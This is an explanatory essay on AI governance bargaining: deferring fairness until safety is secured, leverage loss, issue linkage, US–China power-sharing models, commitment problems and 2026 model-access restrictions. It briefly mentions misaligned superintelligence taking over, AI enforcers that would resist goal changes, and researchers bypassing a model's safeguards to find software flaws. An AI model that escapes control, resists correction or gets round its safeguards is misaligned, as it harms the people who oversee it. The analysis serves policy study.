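# Postponing questions of fairness until AI catastrophe is averted, and the loss of bargaining leverage

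## Securing survival first, and the objection from lost leverage

Governments that negotiate over advanced AI face both the risk of catastrophe and the question of who gets the wealth, power and access that the technology brings. A catastrophe could happen if AI systems far more capable than people escape human control, or if someone uses them to cause one. Many people who work on catastrophic risk favour deferral, which means agreeing on safety first and leaving distributive questions for later. Their critics favour bundling, which means including distributive commitments in the safety agreement, or at least securing them before advanced AI arrives. The critics expect that once advanced AI exists, most of the world will have far less leverage, meaning the ability to get something in a negotiation by offering or withholding what others need.

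Suppose a group of states, led by the home of the best AI companies, asks a country with no frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) to sign a safety accord. The accord caps the size of the systems anyone may train and opens data centres to inspectors, so a country that signs gives up any plan for its own frontier model. The draft has no clause on who will profit from the systems or use them. The leading state proposes to negotiate that in a later round, when the danger has passed. Should the country's government sign?

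### The case for deferral

The simplest reason to sign is that nobody gets a share of anything if humanity goes extinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this thought into a general rule. *Beyond Existential Risk*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the rule and disputes it. Bostrom argued that, for a utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare and is neutral about risk, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He also defended a rule of thumb called maxipok, which says that people acting for the good of all should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's prospects. An unending global tyranny would therefore count, but a world in which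 everyone is safe and fed while one country is a thousand times richer than the rest probably would not.

The philosopher Toby Ord also puts survival first. In *The Precipice* (2020), which the forum post *What is existential security* quotes at length, he proposes that humanity first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low", then undertake a long reflection on what sort of future is worth having, and only then set about achieving it. Even a low risk adds up over time if it stays constant. Ord calculates that a steady risk of 1% per century would leave humanity about 100 more centuries on average, whereas a risk that starts at 1% and shrinks by a tenth each century gives a better than 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. Reaching existential security takes lasting safeguards and major changes to norms and institutions.

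Somebody has to run those safeguards, so securing survival overlaps with deciding who holds power. Creating an inspectorate that can shut down any data centre on Earth, for example, already settles part of that question. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* reports a similar objection, that reducing existential risk constantly trades off against keeping options open, so it may make little sense to treat safety and reflection as separate stages with one taking precedence.

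There is also a diplomatic argument for deferral. The US and China will not soon agree on a just division of AI wealth, and neither will a trade unionist and a venture capitalist, but all of them lose everything if control of AI fails. An agreement limited to preventing that might pass quickly. If the talks also cover how to divide the wealth, each side has a reason to hold out for better terms, and that reason is stronger the longer the settlement will bind. A settlement on AI wealth could bind for a very long time, and AI systems would keep improving while the parties negotiated.

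Another reason to postpone questions of fairness is the hope that a later world would divide things better. According to Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), many believe that major agreements should wait until people know more and have had time to reflect. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work.) The essay concludes in favour of some early deals, but one of its examples supports waiting. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. Most people were struggling through hyperinflation and had no experience of share markets, so they sold almost at once for trivial sums, and the wealth ended up with a small number of insiders. This early, equal division did not last because few people understood what their vouchers represented. The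 example is a stronger argument against letting people sell their claims than against early commitments as such.

A later world should also have more to divide. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that AI might compress a century's worth of technological progress into a decade. They expect that much progress to more than double average incomes, and robotic labour could raise them much further. They point out that rising incomes have tended to go with more spending on safety, less war and more democracy. With that much wealth, a leading state could make every other country better off using a small fraction of its income. They also warn that a small group might keep the gains.

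MacAskill and Moorhouse state the argument for deferral most sharply, though in order to criticise it. Suppose that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is coming. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and no other problem will matter. If it is aligned, we can use it to solve the other problems. Either way, the argument goes, work on anything except alignment is wasted now, and we should leave the rest until later. MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that this is often right. For example, AI will soon far outdo a laboratory that searches for drug candidates by hand today.

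The weak point is the "we" on the second branch. A small group might seize power with the help of only moderately capable AI and then control the superintelligence that came afterwards. Nobody else could ask that system to restore the balance. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that treaties can take years to negotiate, and that superintelligence might not shorten the process much. Waiting makes drug discovery easier, but the two camps disagree about whether it also makes a fair settlement easier to reach.

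Forethought's *Against Maxipok* considers a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian control would reduce the value of all future civilisation by 5%. Maxipok favours the world government, even though the world government's expected value is 0.95, against 0.99 for leaving things alone. If the starting risk were 20%, leaving things alone would be worth only 0.80. The world government has the higher expected value whenever the starting risk is above 5%. So someone who puts the danger from AI well above 5% has good reason to sign a lopsided accord, provided that no other accord is available. Critics of postponing fairness doubt this condition, because they think a fairer accord may be available now and will not be later.

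### The leverage objection, premise by premise

Their argument runs as follows.

1. What a party gets in a negotiation follows from its leverage.
2. A party has leverage only if others need it or fear it.
3. Once advanced AI exists, its owners will neither need nor fear those who lack it.
4. So if the parties leave a distributive question open until then, the winner settles it.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold. Premises 1 and 3 are empirical, and premise 2 is nearly a definition but partly empirical.

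Premise 1 is too strong as it stands, since states and people do give things away out of conscience, habit or respect for law, but it describes hard bargaining fairly well. Forethought's essay on early agreements argues that when a deal expires and is renewed, the new terms will reflect any strength one party has gained in the meantime. The critics' argument also works with a weaker premise, that a party without leverage may still receive something, but only what others choose to give. That would be enough to trouble the government considering the accord, which wants a say in decisions as well as money.

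Most citizens have been needed for their work. *Forging A New AGI Social Contract* describes a centuries-old implicit bargain in which people exchange labour for income, security and a stake in the economy. Companies need workers, governments need the taxes on their wages, and a strike hurts both. AI that replaces most labour would undo that bargain. Votes complicate premise 2, because politicians still need the votes of citizens whose work nobody wants, as long as elections decide who governs. How well laws and elections protect people who have nothing else to bargain with is an open empirical question.

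The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The policy writer Anton Leicht defends a version of it for whole countries in his 2026 essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery*. Leicht assumes that AI progress continues, that American developers take most of the gains, and that AI comes to dominate both the economy and statecraft. Countries without their own frontier AI would then have "vanishingly little economic and political leverage". Their people might live well by today's standards, but the goods they produced, such as Japanese machines or Milanese suits, would buy a shrinking share of the world economy. Leicht compares their military position to that of a society that sat out the Industrial Revolution and then faced steel-hulled steamships with a sailing fleet. The introduction to Tom Reed's interview with Leicht states that if the dominant power wanted such a country's land, or a military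 base there, the country could do very little about it.

Leicht thinks some people will lose more leverage than others. Americans who fear for their jobs still elect the government that can tax, regulate or even expropriate the AI companies, and the evidence that AI will make workers superfluous is mixed. People elsewhere have no vote in that government and no claim on its tax revenue. The premise that leverage will be lost is therefore more plausible for foreign states than for American citizens, and foreign states have a stronger case for haste.

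Even for states it is open to challenge. Leicht, in *A roadmap for AI middle powers*, advises advanced economies other than the United States and China to find a bottleneck, a sector that stands between AI progress and its real-world effects, and to build their economic and foreign policy around it. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, a forum post, says more bluntly that they could withhold AI chips, diplomatic support and military support, and redirect them to China if Washington refused them access to frontier AI. Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) goes further, denying that any single superpower could conquer the AI production system, because so many countries contribute to it.

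If the Bennett School is right about the long run, premise 3 fails, and the government can sign now and bargain afterwards without losing much. The bottlenecks and the chips show only that countries without frontier AI have leverage today, which the critics never denied. A chip supplier stays indispensable only until the leading state, perhaps with AI's help, learns to make the chips itself. The plan in the forum post allows for the possibility that leverage will fade. Its first stage is to use present leverage to secure access, and its back-up is to bind the United States so that it cannot later use its dominance to crush the others.

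### Bundling as issue linkage

Even advocates who care only about safety could learn from this. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht urges safety advocates to focus on the national interests of the countries they address instead of on global governance. A government is more likely to sign an agreement that benefits it. Negotiation scholars call the underlying technique issue linkage, in which the parties settle two or more issues in a single deal. A small example, in arbitrary units of benefit, shows how it can work.

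| | Leading state | Other state |
|---|---|---|
| Safety accord alone | +4 | −1 |
| Transfer alone | −2 | +3 |
| Accord and transfer together | +2 | +2 |

The other state refuses the accord on its own, because giving up its AI programme and admitting inspectors leaves it worse off on balance. The leading state would lose by the transfer, which might be money or access to its systems, so it refuses that on its own. Combined, the two proposals leave both states better off by 2, and both sign. The package works only if the leading state loses less than 4 by the transfer and the other state gains more than 1 from it. If the leading state loses 5 by the transfer, its total falls to −1 and it rejects the whole package, including the accord.

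*An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) uses the economics of exchange to make an optimistic case for linkage, in which it lets countries complete more deals that benefit everyone. But most of the well-publicised linkages of Tollison and Willett's day seemed to them to be attempts by countries to extend their dominance in one area to another. Either could happen with AI. A leading state might offer access in return for a signature, or threaten to cut off access that a country already depends on.

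Sebenius (1983) argued in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding an issue can create or widen the zone of possible agreement, the set of deals that every party prefers to no deal. It can also benefit only one side, or shrink the zone until no deals are left, as the transfer costing 5 does. Added issues also bring complexity, transaction costs and a need for more information, none of which appears in a two-column table.

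Linkage might help enforce an agreement as well as get it signed. *Endogenous strategic issue linkage in international negotiations* (Carraro and Marchiori, 2004) starts from the problem that a country can enjoy the cleaner air from an environmental treaty without joining it, so many stay out. Economists have proposed tying such treaties to a benefit that outsiders do not get, such as shared research. An AI safety accord has the same weakness, since a country that refuses to sign is also safer if everyone else complies. Signatories can withhold access to frontier systems from outsiders, so this access is a natural benefit to tie to the accord.

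Carraro and Marchiori are more guarded about whether countries would choose to link the issues. Linkage may bring more countries into the environmental deal but reduce the number who cooperate on research, so the parties may prefer to keep the two apart. They also cite work by Alesina and colleagues, which finds a trade-off between a coalition's scope and its size, so a coalition that takes on many issues may attract few members. This is a serious drawback for a safety accord that needs nearly every country with a large data centre. There was also little evidence from actual negotiations for a long time. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, pointed out that scholars widely credited linkage with helping states reach agreement, but based this on a few case studies.

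Two features of the example matter to the dispute, and the first is the −1. A government that believes the accord will save it from catastrophe would replace that with a positive number, and the accord would then pass without any transfer. Insisting on a transfer would only add a way for the accord to fail, which is what defenders of deferral fear.

The other is timing, because the table assumes that both halves of the deal happen at once. Suppose the accord takes effect now and the parties leave the transfer for a later round. By then the leading state already has its +4, and the transfer would only lower its payoff by 2. If the leading state no longer needs anything from the other state, it declines, and ends with +4 while the other ends with −1. This is a simple case of the leverage objection. But even if the leading state has promised the transfer in writing, making it will still lower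 its payoff by 2, so it will be just as tempted to refuse.

Critics of deferral claim that waiting forfeits a fair share, while its defenders claim that writing a fair share into a safety agreement early stalls the agreement. These claims could both be true. They concern how bargaining parties behave, so the record of treaties and company pledges is relevant. Those pledges include the proposed Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extreme profits.

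Both sides also have to explain why anyone would keep an early promise. If premise 3 is right, a state that wins a commitment today will be too weak to enforce it when it matters. A reader commenting on Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* raised this objection, writing that history is full of powerful parties who broke earlier deals. Defenders of deferral who use the objection against bundling also weaken their own case, because an offer to discuss a country's share afterwards is also a promise, and a vaguer one.

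## A US–China deal to share power before either side wins

A promise to share power should be easiest to get before anyone knows who will have to keep it. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply this idea to the United States and China, which could agree now that whichever country reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Each would give up some of what it would gain by winning in exchange for protection if it lost. Once one of them has won, it no longer needs that protection, so it has no reason to sign.

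The deal is one of several exceptions that MacAskill and Moorhouse make to the idea of leaving problems for superintelligence to solve. Another concerns precedents. Governments are now setting rules on autonomous weapons that may affect how many drones they build later, and the main treaty on outer space has hardly changed in nearly 60 years. Some early agreements would give countries more time without settling anything. For example, they might agree to send no probes beyond the Solar System for now and decide who gets the stars once they have better advice.

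Power sharing can't be delayed in that way, because it has to be agreed behind a veil of ignorance, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. The same applies within a country. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that virtually every American might agree today that no tiny group should be able to take control of the government. As it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will do more to keep and extend their power, and it will be too late to restrain them.

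### What a chance of winning is worth

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that either side would prefer a guaranteed 20% of all power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything. Moorhouse later modeled this in the 2026 Forethought essay on early agreements. In the model, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all others, and will control 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. Both sides know this and agree on each side's odds of winning.

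Both also value resources logarithmically, which means that every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1, and 10,000 units score 4. A country with an even chance of winning can therefore expect a score of

½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2,

which is the score of 100 units. It would be just as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble. If the two countries split the 10,000 units evenly, each gets 5,000, or fifty times as much.

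At even odds, the two sides together need only 200 units to give up the race, so a deal leaves a surplus of 9,800 units to bargain over. Any split between 1% and 99% is better for both than no deal. Without a deal, each side still has reason to race, because the gamble is worth 100 units and each has only 10 today.

### How fast the weaker side loses leverage

Moorhouse uses the same method for uneven odds. A country whose chance of winning is *p* expects a score of 4*p*, so it will accept no less than 10,000 to the power *p* units. Its rival can get at most the rest of the 10,000 units. Moorhouse is mainly interested in the size of the surplus, but the formula also measures lost leverage. The following table is calculated from the essay's assumptions, and "laggard" means the side that is behind.

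| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Most the laggard can get | Least the laggard would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 | 100 |
| 80% | 1,585 | 8,415 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 6,019 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 3,690 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 880 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 1 |

The laggard's maximum falls slowly at first. A country with a 10% chance of winning could still hold out for up to 60% of everything, but all of that disappears as its chance falls from 10% to zero. Where the two sides settle between the limits depends on how they bargain. If they always split the surplus evenly, the laggard gets 5,000 units at even odds, about 3,010 when the leader's chance is 90%, and about 440 when it is 99%. On these assumptions, the critics of deferral are right that the weaker side loses by waiting, though most of the loss comes late. Even so, the loss could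 be sudden if AI progress can take a leader's chance from 80% to 99% in a few months.

Moorhouse shows that waiting shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the odds are now, even though they might swing back in the laggard's favour. Suppose the leader's chance of winning is 80%, and both sides expect news next year that is equally likely to move it to 99% or 61%. The average chance is still 80%, but the surplus falls from 8,409 units today to an average of about 5,280 after the news. This happens because the surplus grows less when the odds move towards even than it shrinks when they move equally far the other way.

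The leader may still prefer to wait. In this example, if the sides always split the surplus evenly, waiting is worth about as much to the leader as a guaranteed 7,000 units now, but only about 1,470 to the laggard. The laggard should therefore offer the leader enough to settle early. If it gives the leader 7,500 units today and keeps 2,500, both do better than by waiting. Moorhouse concludes more generally that at any point before one side has definitely won, there is a deal that both should prefer to make at once.

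### What the numbers depend on

The surplus depends largely on the logarithmic scale. Suppose instead that every unit is worth as much as the one before, so that 10,000 units are twice as good as 5,000. An even chance of winning is then worth 5,000.5 units to each side. Together they would want 10,001 units to give up the race, but there are only 10,000 to divide, so there is no surplus. A square-root scale, which Moorhouse uses in another example, falls between the two. At even odds it leaves a surplus of about 4,900 units. But when the leader's chance is 90%, the laggard can get at most 1,882 units, compared with 6,019 on the logarithmic scale.

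It is hard to know which scale fits a government. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite US federal guidance on cost-benefit analysis, which assumes that people are somewhat more averse to risk than the logarithmic scale implies. That assumption is reasonable for household income, but leaders who care mainly about being ahead of a rival may be less averse to risk. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and someone who takes this literally would see little value in sharing power.

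The model also assumes that both sides agree on the odds. On the logarithmic scale, if each believes it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand about 6,310 units. Their demands add up to more than 12,600, so no deal is possible. This takes a great deal of overconfidence, since a deal remains possible until both sides put their own chances above about 92%. On the square-root scale, the threshold is only 70%.

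Such disagreement is quite likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often far off. Two countries might even go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. The political scientist James Fearon describes such a case in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In 1904 Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them this, and explaining its war plan might have spoiled the plan. A country with a secret and very capable AI model would face a similar problem, since proving how good the model was might help a rival copy it or defend against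 it.

The model also assumes that the loser keeps only one unit. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, examines the premise that China would expect "near-total" disempowerment if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that a decisive advantage is even possible, because the leader would have to make itself nearly safe from retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. Suppose the loser's weapons secure it 1,000 units, a tenth of the total, and the winner gets 9,000. At even odds, racing is then worth 3,000 units to each side, and the surplus from a deal falls from 9,800 units to 4,000. The countries therefore need a deal most if the loser would be almost powerless, but such a deal is also the hardest to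 enforce, because the loser could do little if the winner broke it.

Moorhouse's calculation leaves out the possibility that the race ends in catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes this risk in a game-theoretic model of the superpowers. It finds that a moratorium can be in a country's own interest if the harm to it from an uncontrolled superintelligence would exceed its expected gain from supremacy. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) likewise argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating.

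Moorhouse's model can roughly account for this risk. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the race ends in a disaster as bad for both sides as losing, and that a deal would remove this danger. A leader with a 99% chance of winning if there is no disaster would then accept about 1,470 units, down from 9,120 without the risk, and the laggard could get up to about 8,530. This is an argument for bundling, because a leader who fears losing control of AI has more reason to concede something for the other side's restraint. The argument works only if the leader needs that restraint, since a leader that could remove the danger by slowing down on its own would have no reason to give up anything.

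### Why the winner would break the promise

If the two countries agree on an even split and the United States then wins, it controls 10,000 units and owes China half of them. China has only 1 unit and cannot force the United States to hand over its share. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that is good for both sides fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it.

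Fearon shows that this can happen even if the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly and neither is especially greedy. A state that is growing stronger will be able to demand more later, and nobody can guarantee that it will hold back, so its rival may attack while it still can. The rival may do this even if it expects no invasion because, in Fearon's words, "it fears the peace it will have to accept". Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wished to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

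Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in several kinds of conflict. Two parties divide a stream of benefits over time, and either can use force to lock in a share, although fighting destroys some of what they are dividing. Let *B* be the value of the whole stream, *M*₁ and *M*₂ what each party could secure by force, and *δ* the weight that they give to the next period compared with this one. If party 1 is growing stronger, bargaining breaks down when

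*δM*₁(next period) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

The left side measures how much power is shifting to party 1. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each party gets as much as it could by fighting. So a large, sudden shift in power can wreck a deal that would leave both parties better off.

Powell's reasoning also limits what a rising power can offer. It can hand over what it has now, but its rival will believe a promise about the future only up to the amount that the rising power could not take back by force. A country with a decisive strategic advantage could take back nearly everything, so almost all of its credible offer has to come from what it has now. In Moorhouse's model, the country has 10 units now, while an even split would require it to hand over 5,000.

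Fearon suggests that the rising state could get around this by transferring some of the sources of its strength. European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains, so that the rivals had less reason to attack. In AI, the leading state might transfer chips or trained models. Handing these over irrevocably now, instead of promising compensation later, would both compensate the laggard and make it harder to beat.

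A country that is behind in the AI race can also gain leverage by threatening war. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a scenario in which the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war if development continues. The two governments then sign an agreement under which China mostly checks that the Americans are going slowly, and might also get the previous generation of models or a share of American growth. China's leverage comes from its capacity to do harm, and its chance of winning the race hardly matters. But a decisive American advantage would remove that capacity too, so China would be wise to secure these benefits early.

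### Ways of holding the winner to it

A winner might keep its promise to protect its reputation. Patell and Guest, who ask how the United States could assure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, expect this motive to be too weak on its own. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Foreign governments punish bad faith in later dealings, but a dominant state may not care about those. The officials who made the promise may also have left office, or power may have changed them. Making a sacrifice in advance to show good faith does not prove much either, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same sacrifice to avoid a war before it had won.

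Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, where a country deposits assets that it loses if it breaks the agreement. The difficulty is that what a country can deposit today is small compared with what it could gain by breaking the agreement. In Moorhouse's model, the United States could deposit all 10 units it owns today and still gain 5,000 by breaking an even split.

**Balanced growth.** The two powers could agree to grow in proportion, so that neither ever wins, and to retaliate against small violations before they become large ones. Moorhouse compares this to the treaties that limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, which relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Balanced growth works only if each side can see what the other is doing and no single violation can be decisive. Fearon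 explains the second condition with two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot deter them from shooting, because the victim would be dead and unable to retaliate. A secret AI project that produced a sudden lead could be decisive in the same way. Some contributors to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) think that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI.

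A staged deal might cover only the resources that people are likely to use in the next 20 years, with a promise to renegotiate near the end of that period. This limits the damage from a bad agreement. Moorhouse thinks the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 may have been possible because it provided for a review after 30 years. But if one side's chance of winning has risen to 99% by the time the two sides renegotiate, the other can get no more than 880 units, however good the first deal was. Both sides will foresee this and may race to be ahead on the renewal date, which could destroy the original deal as well.

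**Self-commitment through AI.** Moorhouse suggests that a country could give AI systems the power to enforce the deal against its own government. The systems might retaliate automatically if the other side cheated, or damage their own country's assets if it cheated. The other side would need to know that the systems would do this. Patell and Guest point out that developers cannot yet make AI systems reliably refuse certain requests. A rival would also have to verify how the known systems behave and be confident that no secret ones exist. Even a system that keeps the agreement might help build a successor that breaks it.

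A device that forced the winner to share power could also add to the danger that a safety agreement is supposed to reduce. Many researchers think that people must be able to change an AI system's goals to prevent accidents, and Patell and Guest note that a permanent guarantee would probably have to suppress this ability. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that automatic commitments could also enable extortion and brinkmanship, and leave people no way to step back in a crisis.

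Hardware enforcement might avoid some of this. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding mechanisms to AI chips that would act as a trusted third party, checking and enforcing rules for both states without revealing private information. The chips' enclosures would have to withstand tampering by determined governments, including one with the chips on its own soil.

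**A joint enforcer.** The United States and China could build an impartial military force, run by AI systems they had both helped design and strong enough to deter either from breaking the deal. In the past, such a force would have been the most valuable thing on Earth to capture. Moorhouse hopes that jointly designed AI systems could be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Building such systems would require the same technical advances as self-commitment, but the stakes would be higher, because a fault in the enforcer would put the world's strongest military force outside anyone's control.

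The two powers could also merge some of their functions until neither could do without the other. European countries did this with trade policy and competition rules, and many also adopted a common currency. Moorhouse cites a proposal by Goldstein and Salib for rival powers to develop frontier AI jointly. But European integration took decades, and an AI race may leave only a few years. Joint development also gives each partner the knowledge to continue alone.

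Moorhouse briefly mentions another option, which is a more modest deal. Based on the model, this option seems to deserve more attention. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and the winner promises the loser only a small share of the 10,000 units. The table shows what each side's position is worth before either has won, and how much richer the winner would become by breaking its promise. The figures are again calculated from the essay's assumptions.

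| Share promised to the loser | Worth to each side before the race | Winner's gain from breaking the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | – |
| 1% | 995 | 1% |
| 10% | 3,000 | 11% |
| 20% | 4,000 | 25% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100% |

A promise to give the loser 1% makes each side's position almost ten times as valuable, and the winner would gain very little by breaking it. Concern for its reputation might be enough to make the winner keep a promise of that size, but would hardly make it honor an even split. Even if a loser with 1% is safe and rich by today's standards, it will have little say in what happens next.

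Moorhouse is "fairly unsure" that a large power-sharing deal could hold, but more hopeful than not, partly because the two sides could combine several of these methods. Moorhouse adds that both sides might accept a deal with some chance of falling apart. Whether they would accept that risk depends on what they give up in the meantime. If China signed for an even split and kept racing, even an unreliable American promise would improve its prospects. If it stopped racing as part of the deal, it would end up with 1 unit whenever the United States broke its promise. With even odds of winning the race, China would then do better by signing only if it believed the promise had at least a 54% chance of holding.

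### Signing before anyone understands the stakes

Even an enforceable deal could be a mistake. A bad outcome alone would not make it one, just as buying home insurance is sensible even if the house never burns down. The Forethought essay describes a more worrying case, in which people later realise that their reasoning was poor from the start. They might sell a claim on future resources because they cannot imagine wanting more than they have, or because someone has pressured or confused them. If AI has replaced most paid work by then, they will not be able to earn the money back. The wealthy and well-connected may also understand what the claims are worth before everyone else does, as insiders did with Russia's privatisation vouchers.

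States are better informed than a family with a voucher, but they could also misjudge a deal. A government may not know what it will value after an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress that could follow once AI systems improve AI themselves. Its officials might have to rely on AI advice they do not fully understand. A government that signs away a share of the future also does so on behalf of people who have no say in the deal, including some not yet born.

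Moorhouse proposes several guardrails, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to show that they understand a deal before they sign it. Society could also cap the share of their future resources that people may stake, perhaps at 10%. A similar limit on selling vouchers would have left each Russian with nine-tenths of their original claim. On the model's assumptions, states would lose surprisingly little from a cap. If the winner may promise no more than 10%, each side's position at even odds is worth 3,000 units, more than half of what an even split would give it.

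Rules for voiding bad deals are harder to apply between states than between individuals. Courts already release people from some contracts that they signed under duress or by mistake. Moorhouse would allow wider grounds, and suggests that the parties could let a future AI model decide whether their deal was ill-conceived. The model would have to distinguish a deal that was foolish when the parties made it from one that merely turned out badly. In a power-sharing deal, the winner would have a strong reason to argue that the original terms were a mistake, and it might also control the model that decides. A clause meant to protect people from rash promises would then give the winner a seemingly legitimate way to break its promise to share power.

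MacAskill (2026) proposes a compromise on timing. When AI reaches a threshold set by technical benchmarks and confirmed by an expert panel, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. Countries that also verifiably paused could send delegates to draft treaties on matters such as AI development, newly accessible resources in space, and economic power once human labour is no longer needed. They would have far better AI advice than anyone has today and would still meet before the greatest danger. But if the leader's chance of winning had reached 95% by then, the most the other side could get would already have fallen from 9,900 units to 3,690.

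## Countries without frontier AI and the access restrictions of 2026

Moorhouse's model has two players, and either could win. Almost every other country has no chance of winning, so it can't offer to give one up in a bargain. Any leverage Brazil, Japan or the Netherlands has over the leading states must come from something else those states need, such as chips, electricity or consent. The leverage objection holds for these countries only if advanced AI removes those needs.

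Leicht counts 193 countries without a frontier developer of their own to tax and regulate. They bear the risks of AI even if they never adopt it, because criminals can use it against them from anywhere and foreign competitors can use it to undercut their exporters. They are less certain to get the benefits, because American developers have reasons to serve trusted American customers first. The developers fear misuse of their models and distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one, and they may also run short of computing power. A country that gets frontier AI late becomes less competitive in what it sells, so it has less to offer the next time it asks for access.

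For many purposes, a slightly older model is probably good enough, so a delay of a few months would hardly matter. Leicht replies that no fixed standard is good enough in cyberattack and defence or in financial trading, because the result depends on how good the other side's AI is.

### Who could use the best models in 2026

Until 2026, the best American models were available to most customers who could pay. In early April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to members of a programme called Project Glasswing. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and let in more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. According to Leicht, the first list included no company or government from outside the United States. When Anthropic told the US government that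 it wanted to expand the list, officials objected, citing security and scarce computing power.

Anthropic had been planning to give foreign organizations access quickly, according to an executive quoted on 16 April in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). The large expansion came on 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. By then, the first American members had used the model for about eight weeks.

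On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on early access to new models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to design a scheme in which developers give the federal government up to 30 days with a highly capable model before releasing it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Leicht describes the result as exclusive access for the US government, but the scheme is voluntary and the order rules out compulsory licensing.

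The order has no expiry date. At the end of June, Anthropic promised the government "expanded early access" to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Another clause may matter more to other countries than the 30 days. Under it, US officials help developers choose the trusted partners who get a model next, and foreign governments have no part in that choice.

The export-control action ten days later was compulsory. On 9 June, Anthropic had released a new model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to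 the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

The government issued the order after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but if it is right, foreigners could already use a Chinese model to find the flaws that Fable 5 had identified.

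Anthropic then trained a filter to block the technique, and the government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. Users worldwide regained access the next day, after almost three weeks without it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026).

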